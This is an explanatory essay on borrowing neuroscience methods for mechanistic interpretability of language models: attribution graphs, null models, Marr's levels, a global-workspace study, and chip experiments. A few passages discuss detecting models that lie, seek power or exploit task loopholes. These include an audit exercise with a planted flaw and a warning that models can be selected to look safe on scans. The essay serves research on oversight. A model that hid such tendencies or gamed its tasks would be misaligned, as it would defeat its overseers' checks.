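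Interventions, the fifth advantage, have carried over well. In optogenetics, neuroscientists genetically alter nerve cells so that light can switch them on or off. In an artificial network, a few lines of code can do the same to any neuron or single weight. Olah mentions researchers who removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and others who blinded a game-playing program to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Another group rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted their version into the working model.

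The last advantage is that researchers can all study the same network. Each mouse has different nerve cells, so a neuroscientist cannot examine the cell that a colleague has described. Even the colleague soon loses access to it, because probes have to come out and animals die. Everyone who works on InceptionV1 can look up neuron 4c:447 and find the same car detector. Olah says he and his collaborators know thousands of such neurons, which serve as starting points for exploring the rest of the network.

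Different research groups can study identical copies of a language model only if its developer releases the weights. Anyone can download Google's Gemma 2, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals.

Olah also mentions the moral benefit of not having to decide whether an experiment justifies an animal's suffering, or ask an ethics board for permission. But he thinks people should consider whether artificial networks might themselves deserve moral concern at some point.

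### One sentence traced and checked

This access let Lindsey and colleagues build a graph for the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the branch from Dallas to Texas meets a second branch, which runs from the word "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capital cities. They chose their labels and groupings before testing the graph, so they could not adjust them afterwards to fit the results.

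If the two branches are separate, suppressing one should not affect the other. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model finished the sentence with something that was not a capital.

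The California features that made the model answer "Sacramento" came from a second graph, for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The researchers could also substitute features for places that are not US states, but they had to activate those features more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit about states. The Dallas graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined.

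Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. In the joint work of 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar sentence about Dallas in a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and again found the route through Texas, along with the shortcut. The replications match many of the original findings, though on smaller models whose behaviour is often less interesting.

Full access has not made the tracing complete, however. Even for the quarter or so of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues' method worked well, the graphs leave a lot out. The substitute model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" that represent the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain the original's attention patterns, which the researchers take as given. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph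 shows that the model took "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not how it located the name.

Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. When the researchers change a group of features, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer match the graph. Only later effects can show that the graph is wrong, and the researchers give the most weight to the model's final output.

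A graph also covers just one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. The joint study compares it to a record of a single run of a program. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their own tool is responsible for the difference, because its training preserves information but not its geometrical arrangement. Full access to a network evidently does not settle which description is right.

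### The Human Genome Project as a model

Tracing one sentence at a time will not produce a map of a whole model, so some researchers look to large mapping projects in biology. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, the investor Roelof Botha compared the plans of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, with the Human Genome Project. He said that biologists first learned to read DNA and are now starting to edit it to cure diseases and improve crops. Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, agreed and said the company thinks about that analogy a lot.

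At the end of the interview, Ho predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", which the podcast's host described as fully decoding neural networks. Ho was more cautious elsewhere. He called the existing maps partial, said nobody had yet worked out how to make precise edits without side effects, and thought a full understanding might require a new idea of what a network's basic units are. His company sells interpretability, and he described himself as very biased about its prospects.

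The project Botha had in mind ran from 1990 to 2003. Its main goal was to find the order of the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. In June 2000 they announced a draft that covered 90 per cent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The finished version of April 2003 covered 92 per cent and had fewer than 400 gaps. Another consortium filled the remaining gaps in 2022.

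The United States spent about $2.7 billion on the Human Genome Project, by NHGRI's account. The often-quoted figure of $3 billion was the original estimate. Besides the human sequence, the money paid for new technology, the genomes of other organisms and research on ethics. The human sequence itself cost somewhere between $500 million and $1 billion worldwide.

The Human Genome Project is an attractive precedent for interpretability researchers. Many scientists were deeply sceptical of it in 1990, as NHGRI recalled when the project ended, but it finished more than two years early and under budget. It also succeeded without testing a particular hypothesis. Lindsey's group similarly wants to look inside a model with as few assumptions as possible and stay open to unexpected findings.

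At meetings in Bermuda that began in 1996, the genome researchers agreed to release sequences soon after producing them, so other scientists did not have to wait for the finished genome. The project also gave everyone the same reference, a composite of DNA from 20 people, with 70 per cent of it from one person.

Interpretability has begun to build similar resources. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced free software for making attribution graphs of open models. People can also make and explore the graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website, without running any software themselves, and visitors had generated more than 7,000 by the time of the joint study. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and other projects publish trained dictionaries of features that anyone can use. The open models are the equivalent of the reference genome, although many of the questions people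 most want answered concern commercial models whose weights are private.

NHGRI estimates that sequencing a second reference human genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. By late 2015, a laboratory could produce a good draft of a person's genome for less than $1,500. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, which draws on NHGRI's data, gives $525 for 2022. The later genomes were cheaper partly because they were drafts and because a computer could assemble them using the first one as a guide. Whether a map of one artificial network would make the next one cheaper depends on how much the two networks have in common.

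Interpretability researchers do have one reason to expect their work to become easier that genomics researchers lacked. Ho points out that language models write the labels for features, so the labelling should improve as the models do. Part of the human work on each prompt is already quick. Lindsey and colleagues say that when their method succeeds, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes.

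The comparison is weakest on the idea of a finite target, because it is unclear what in a network corresponds to the DNA sequence. If it is the weights, the equivalent of the Human Genome Project is complete as soon as training ends, because the developer then has the full sequence.

If a network's features correspond to the genome's sequence, nobody knows how many there are. Amodei says that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that guess, the features found cover at most 3 per cent of the concepts. Biologists could estimate the genome's length from the amount of DNA in a cell before they could read it, so "90 per cent" had a definite meaning in 2000. The percentage for Claude 3 Sonnet depends on Amodei's guess and on what counts as one concept.

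In the podcast, Ho suggested measuring progress differently, by the percentage of a network's activity that the extracted features reconstruct. However, the joint study shows that a substitute model can improve on one reasonable measure and get worse on another. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for GPT-2, an older language model, further to bring its predictions closer to the original's, the gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of influence on the output that the graphs traced to the prompt, rather than to unexplained errors, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The difference is small, but genome researchers did not have to choose between measures in this way when they counted the bases they had read.

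Ho's company, Goodfire, has also studied a network that models DNA itself. With the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, it trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, which predicts the next base in a DNA sequence. Ho said that some features matched DNA elements that biologists had already annotated. Others matched nothing known, and might be either undiscovered biology or just part of how the network calculates. The annotations gave the researchers an independent check on their labels, which is harder to get for features such as sarcasm or deception in a language model.

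### Medical scans for models

Amodei describes a more practical goal. He wants the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would probably reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to tricks that bypass its safeguards. A developer could then treat the problem with further training and scan the model again, as a doctor might prescribe a drug and check its effect. In his 2025 essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems with the combined abilities of "a country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

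A scan of this kind would need less than Ho's full decoding. Doctors find brain tumours without a complete theory of the brain, using scanners that cannot show individual nerve cells. But they learned what a tumour looks like by comparing many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Interpretability researchers also need cases in which they know the right diagnosis.

In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the teams needed the tools, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

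Lindsey and colleagues, who build the tools, also warn of a very significant chance that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. A search that found nothing would therefore be only modest evidence that a model was safe. Treating a model and scanning it again raises a further problem that medicine mostly avoids. If developers use scan results to decide how to train a model, they may select for one that merely looks healthy on the scan.

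### An appeal to neuroscientists

Amodei's essay invites neuroscientists to move into interpretability, because data from artificial networks is much easier to collect and some of the findings may help explain brains. Olah made the same appeal in person, or nearly so, in 2026. He gave a keynote by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. He asked the organisers not to post it online, so what follows comes from one neuroscientist's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*

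According to this account, Olah said that the audience had two to three years to influence how AI affects the world. He described work that Anthropic published shortly afterwards, in which researchers found patterns of activation for emotions such as joy, anger and loneliness in a language model. Turning these patterns up or down changed the model's behaviour. The patterns followed the emotion relevant at each point in the text, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model. The paper extends the 2025 approach from facts and rhymes to something closer to temperament. The researchers warn that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

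Olah gave the neuroscientists two main reasons to join in. Brains and language models both have neurons, and language models are easier to study, so if researchers cannot understand a language model, they probably cannot understand a brain either. The account agrees with both points. The second is a good reason for neuroscientists to pay attention if interpretability fails, but success with language models would not show that brains can be understood too, since much of it might come from access that neuroscientists will never have.

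The audience at the talk applauded a hostile question, and people posted mocking memes in the conference chat. According to the account, Olah misjudged who was in the room. People interested in intelligence in general might once have gone into neuroscience, but many have since moved to AI, where there is more money. Those who stayed mostly want to understand animals and their brains, and the account's writer would still rather study the intelligence of a worm.

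## The view that methods should be borrowed and the metaphor dropped

Researchers can use neuroscience's methods on a language model without believing that the model resembles a brain, just as statisticians use the same tests on crop yields and hospital records. Several groups want interpretability researchers to adopt neuroscience's experimental controls and its ways of dividing up a question, and to learn from its mistakes, without basing their arguments on any resemblance between nerve cells and artificial neurons.

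Lindsay (2022) explains in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* why methods can be borrowed without the metaphor. Every method depends on assumptions about its data, such as that responses vary from trial to trial. If the data meet those assumptions, the method applies, whatever kind of system produced them. A neuroscientist who records from two species performing the same task would use the same analysis on both, and might discover that they solve it in different ways. Bartha's test supports the same conclusion, because only the fit between the method and its data has to carry over.

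### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s, held that a full explanation of an information-processing system must answer questions at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register does, which is to add. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out the steps, which could be gears or a silicon chip.

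A clerk who adds 89 and 12 on paper gets 101. A chip that adds the same numbers in binary, 1011001 and 0001100, gets 1100101, which is also 101. The answers therefore don't show which algorithm produced them. A list of the chip's parts doesn't show the algorithm directly either, because someone still has to work out what the parts represent. Interpretability researchers have this difficulty with the language models described earlier, which seem to add with a helix or with a lookup table depending on the tool used to study them.

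He and colleagues apply the levels to deception. At the computational level, researchers would define what counts as lying for an AI system and measure when a model lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and whether it uses one procedure for all lies or several. At the implementation level, they would look for the circuits involved. He and colleagues think that interpretability has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. A team that finds a "deception circuit" before defining deception may not be able to tell whether the circuit is used for lies, fiction or politeness.

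The levels are not always clearly separate. Some networks trained to recognise objects in images rely mostly on texture, while people rely more on shape. One researcher might conclude that the networks and people perform the same task with different algorithms, and another that the networks perform a different task, recognising textures. He and colleagues accept both descriptions. They also suspect that algorithm and implementation are less distinct in artificial networks than in brains, because artificial neurons are much simpler than nerve cells.

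Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, work through the example of factual recall. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and recall as supplying the attribute when given the subject and relation. They then propose an algorithm in which the subject, the relation and the combination of the two each raise the scores of associated attributes, and the attribute with the highest total is selected. In a simplified example with invented numbers, "France" might add 3 to "Paris", 3 to "euro" and 2 to "Lyon", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome", so "Paris" is selected with a total of 5.

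Vilas and colleagues add a level below the algorithm for the basic operations from which a network builds the algorithm's steps. They suggest key-value memory as such an operation. A key detects a pattern such as "France", and a value promotes the words associated with it. At the implementation level, both MLP layers and attention layers can work as key-value memories.

An account this detailed can fail in specific ways. In the invented case, removing the contribution of "capital" should leave "Paris" and "euro" tied, and it would count against the account if "Paris" still clearly came out ahead. Vilas and colleagues want severe tests, which would probably expose a proposed mechanism if it were wrong. At a minimum, the mechanism should predict something that researchers would not also see in an untrained model. Researchers should also try their methods on systems whose design they already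 know.

Vilas and colleagues disagree with researchers who hope to start from the smallest parts and work upwards without a prior theory. They argue that choosing to study neurons rather than directions is already an assumption, and that people rarely test assumptions they have not stated. They cite research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits lie but understood what each part does much better once they had hypotheses about the steps involved.

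Starting from theory is also difficult because it requires a candidate algorithm. As He and colleagues point out, engineers usually train a network because nobody has one. Lindsey's work on rhyming couplets suggests that the two approaches can correct each other, since evidence from inside the model overturned his group's hypothesis about the steps it takes to write a couplet.

### Trying out neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

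Lindsay instead proposes that neuroscientists try their standard analyses on artificial networks, where they can easily check whether the analyses lead to true explanations. They rarely check this now, partly because the decisive experiment is often impossible in a living brain.

Her hypothetical example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. The researcher uses demixed principal component analysis to look for a few patterns of activity that each correspond to one aspect of the task. The method may fail to separate the digit patterns from the noise patterns. If it succeeds, the researcher removes the noise patterns from the network's activity and checks whether the network classifies digits better.

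Lindsay ranks the possible outcomes of an analysis from worst to best: the result cannot be interpreted, it offers some intuition but suggests no experiment, it suggests an experiment, or that experiment confirms the original insight. Researchers would choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, because journal readers seldom learn how often an analysis produced nothing useful.

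Studies of artificial networks have already cast doubt on a common tool in neuroscience, measuring how selectively a cell responds to stimuli. Neuroscientists long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one stimulus is important for processing it. In the studies Lindsay reviews, this selectivity had much less to do with a network's performance than the assumption implies, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

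Lindsay considers it an advantage to test a tool on a system that nobody understands, because researchers who know the right answer in advance may steer the analysis towards it. A more serious limit than this lack of understanding is that some tools analyse random variation or rhythms in brain activity, which most artificial networks lack. A tool that succeeds on artificial networks could also fail on an evolved brain. Failure on an artificial network is harder to excuse, since the data are complete and free of noise.

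### Declaring the graph in advance

Network neuroscientists treat the brain as a graph, with cells or regions as nodes and connections as edges. They have spent two decades measuring such graphs and learning how the measurements can mislead. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous 2026 workshop paper, recommends their methods to interpretability researchers, who now draw graphs of features and of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The paper's argument relies only on the methods, and it rejects the claim that transformers are brains.

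One transformer can yield many graphs. The nodes could be neurons, heads or features. The edges could stand for weights, which correspond to the brain's physical connections, or for correlations between activations, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity. They could also stand for effective connectivity, the influence one part has on another under given conditions. *A Path Already Walked* therefore requires researchers to declare their nodes, edges and prompts, the behaviour the graph should predict, and a null model before they make any claim about a graph. A null model is a randomised comparison system that shows what a measurement would give if there were no structure of interest.

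The invented car detector shows how much the choice of edges matters. One way to estimate effective connectivity is to calculate how much the output would change for a tiny change in an input, square the result and average it over many inputs. On the photograph with the large dog, lowering the fur neuron's activation from 2 to 1.99 leaves the detector's output at zero, so the neuron seems to have no influence, but switching it off raises the output to 0.7. For this reason the workshop paper treats the calculation as a stand-in for effective connectivity, not as an intervention.

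The null model matters just as much. A motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a network than chance would lead one to expect. Suppose a researcher studies a graph of attention heads and counts the triangles in which head A influences B and C, and B also influences C. She finds 48. To judge whether this is a lot, she counts the same pattern in many randomised graphs and calculates a z-score:

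z = (real count − average randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

Suppose her randomised graphs keep the triangles but point every arrow in a random direction. Of the eight ways to point three arrows, two make a closed loop, so the average count is three quarters of 48, or 36. If the standard deviation is 3, then

z = (48 − 36) / 3 = 4

which looks like a striking excess. But earlier layers of a transformer influence later ones and not the other way round, so its heads cannot form closed loops. If she randomises the graph again and preserves the order of the layers, the average might be 46.5, and z would drop to 0.5. Her first result would have shown only that transformers have layers.

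*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments but lists eight predictions, each with a result that would count against it. One is that motif z-scores should sort fine-tuned models into groups that behave alike. This prediction fails if the groups disappear under a well-calibrated null model. Another concerns controllability, a measure of how easily one can push a whole network into a new state by acting on a few nodes. The most controllable nodes should overlap with the places where experiments show that steering works, and the prediction fails if there is no overlap.

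Committing to such criteria in advance is wise, because a researcher can get many different answers by adjusting the threshold for an edge, the prompts and the null model. It is still unclear whether the graphs are worth the effort. The paper's first proposed benchmark is whether a graph statistic predicts a model's behaviour better than a simple count of its components.

### From a finding to a mechanism

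Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to draw up five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Each is meant to block an inference that researchers in both fields have made too quickly:

- Results depend on measurement. Researchers should not attribute a pattern to the network if it might come from the way they measured it.
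- The unit of explanation is a hypothesis. Finding neurons that respond to faces does not show that the network recognises faces neuron by neuron.
- A network may carry information that it does not use. Being able to read a property from the activations does not show that the property affects the output.
- Knowing that a part matters is different from knowing its role. Researchers cannot infer what a part does just because disabling it disrupts a behaviour, as they learned from songbirds: briefly silencing one brain area disrupted their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same area the singing recovered.
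- A list of roles is not a mechanism. It leaves out how the parts depend on one another, which in one study of mice emerged only when researchers compared silencing one side of a brain area with silencing both.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same. They should not mistake the parts of one network for the mechanism itself, because an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change.

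Hu and colleagues report no new experiments, and most of these warnings were already familiar individually, but together they help a reader judge how much a study has shown. In the Dallas study, the switch to "Sacramento" shows that the model uses its features for U.S. states in roughly the role that Lindsey's group proposed. Disrupting either of the two branches largely spared the other, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. He and colleagues consider this stronger evidence that two functions are separate than the effects of damage to a single part. The similar route in Gemma 2 is a first step toward finding what stays the same across models, but the comparison is limited because both models' graphs came from the same kind of tool.

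### Dead salmon and random networks

Neuroscience's best-known warning about false positives is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The researchers put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time falsely identified active spots in the salmon's brain.

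The cause was the number of tests. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 130,000 of them, and researchers test each one separately. If chance alone makes one voxel in a thousand look active, about 130 will look active in a brain with no activity. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000004 for each voxel. *Trawling the brain*, in Science News, reported that the salmon's brain showed no active regions when Bennett's group reanalysed the data with a check against chance results.

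In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem, but a harder one to fix. Their equivalent of the fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, have produced plausible explanations of such networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculating

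p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

If 3 of 100 copies do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

They tried this on BERT, an older language model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was favourable beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The word "the" is an article regardless of how a network processes it, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore attributes to the network structure that was already in its input.

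The same control can also support a claim. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Before any layer had processed the names, the probes explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After randomised layers had processed them, this fell to about 38 per cent. By the final layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomised version, so training had added some spatial information.

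Interpretability researchers can use a network with normal architecture and random weights as a control. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, because they cannot build a brain with normal anatomy and random connections. The control takes little compute, and some versions need only a single run of the network. Full access to the network therefore makes this borrowed method more powerful than it was in its original field.

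But a random network is a weak baseline. Doing better than it suggests that training produced something, but several incompatible explanations may still fit. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the network still works, so A looks like the whole circuit. If she switches A off instead, B looks like the whole circuit. The two explanations are equally simple, so she can't choose between them by simplicity. She can rule out B alone by setting A to 1 while the input is 0, because the output becomes 1. The same experiment on B rules out A alone. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

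Méloux and colleagues do not ask for such tests in exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. A researcher can browse features and draw what she sees without a null model, as Hooke did with cork, but she needs one if she claims to have found how the network works.

### The global workspace

Borrowing a theory is riskier than borrowing a control, because a theory brings claims about how the system works. In July 2026, a group at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something that functions like the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

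In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the workspace theory, according to which the brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace with limited room, where all the other processes, including speech, memory and planning, can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who adjusts her posture without noticing but can describe and control a plan to go shopping. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which nerve cells with long fibres spread the information through the brain. In their version, a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness triggers ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining rise in activity across distant regions.

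Gurnee's group built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for a workspace in a language model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly, the same kind of calculation that missed the fur neuron's influence on the car detector. The lens averages the effects of activations on the model's later words over many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it. The group calls the resulting set of representations the J-space.

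MindBlog reports that the J-space satisfied all five properties. It identifies a workspace by contents that are available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. A social media summary, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The J-space affected performance even though its activity was smaller in magnitude than that of other representations.

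Some of these signatures are stronger evidence than others. The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so the model's ability to report them is unsurprising. Broad availability is also partly built into the architecture, because every later layer of a transformer can read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The loss of reasoning without the loss of fluent speech is more informative, since neither the lens nor the architecture guarantees it. But it is a single dissociation, and reasoning may be easier to disrupt than grammar. Blocking an equally large random set of directions would test this, and running the lens on a randomised network would show how many of the signatures appear without training.

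A match in function would also not show that the mechanism is the same. In the brain, ignition depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions. A transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last, and its later layers can influence earlier ones only through the tokens it outputs, which become part of its input.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), locates the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. The two had exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey in May and June, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response. Few people are better placed to notice where a model departs from the theory, but they are commenting on work that their theory inspired and that they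 helped to shape.

The title of their commentary includes the word "conscious", which the title of the Anthropic paper does not. A close enough match to the workspace theory might be evidence that a model is conscious for someone who accepts the theory as a complete account of consciousness, but not for someone who thinks it explains only how people gain access to information. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Neuroscientists developed the theory partly by comparing what volunteers said they had seen with what happened in their brains. A language model's reports are harder to use this way, because it learned from human writing how people describe their experiences.

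## The view that the failures of neuroscience carry over to artificial networks

*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, in which a neuroscientist describes Olah's keynote, also says that a biologist could not understand a radio in 2002 and a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor in 2017. Its answer to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot is "maybe". Sceptics about mechanistic interpretability think the answer will be no again. The radio and the microprocessor matter to their case because engineers fully understand both. If the methods of biology cannot explain such machines, nobody can blame the failure on noisy data or poor access.

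### A biologist and a broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it and had published more than 23,000 on p53, a single protein that suppresses tumours, yet p53 seemed more mysterious as the papers accumulated. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) asked whether something was wrong with the way biologists work. A schoolteacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined his colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio, which has about a hundred components.

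They would first buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios stopped playing. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a long metal rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that the radio can work without the rod but needs a graphite object, which he names the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs. Both camps correctly reported what happened when they removed a part, without understanding what the part was for. An engineer would presumably recognise the two parts as aerials for different wavebands.

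A catalogue of parts would sometimes be enough to repair a radio, for example if one component had visibly burnt out. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable components are out of tune, which changes neither their appearance nor their connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could repair such a radio because engineers have a formal language. Their circuit diagrams use standard symbols and give the value of each component, so any engineer can calculate what a circuit will do and recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. Biologists drew diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and arrows connecting it to everything else, from which they could predict very little.

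This diagnosis only partly fits artificial networks, because their weights already give an exact quantitative description. Researchers lack the higher-level part of the engineer's language, a set of modules that behave the same wherever they appear. Without such modules, even 30 million labelled features are closer to the biologists' catalogue than to a circuit diagram.

### Three video games as behaviour

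Lazebnik only imagined his experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a more ambitious version on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run real games and gave the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

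Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator had no joystick and was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour consisted of the chip starting up a game.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. This unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to see whether any led to this description.

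They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their wiring. One type stored information in time with the chip's clock, and others mostly turned a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, though in a brain these groups might have passed for types of cell. The wiring diagram had made the simulation possible, but it did not show how the processor works.

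They then disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) Each transistor helps perform a simple operation, such as addition, that any program can use. One game may fail because its opening code needs an operation that the other two happen not to use. A researcher who did not know how the chip works might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. With a different set of games, the same transistor might seem specialised for something else, or essential for everything.

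Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which show how strongly a nerve cell responds to different stimuli. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew that none of the five they presented directly helped set it. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game use different code and also put different colours on the screen.

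Correlations were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors acted independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells, and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. But the pattern also appears in this chip, whose parts interact very simply, so researchers can infer little from it about the kind of interaction.

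Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over regions of the chip, much as a brain scanner or a large electrode does. The averages rose and fell in rhythms that resembled those of a brain, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of repeated operations. They then used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, the method failed to detect the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who did not already know the chip could not have told the correct links from the false one.

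Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six patterns, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, and the chip needs both signals to work, but the findings do not explain how it processes information. Sparse autoencoders are a related method, so a correct label for one of their features could also fail to explain how a network processes information.

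### Objections to the chip experiment

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some neuroscientists told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain. The brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A computer can run any number of programs without changing its circuits, but learning changes the brain's circuits.

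An artificial network is more like a brain than a chip on all of these points. Nobody designed its mechanisms, its weights are its program, and Lindsey's group found parallel paths for almost every prompt they examined. By Bartha's test, the failure on the chip therefore does not transfer directly to artificial networks. But spare paths can make a network harder to study, because a researcher can disable an important part and see no change. On the chip, the damage was obvious, since disabling any one of 1,560 of its transistors stopped every game.

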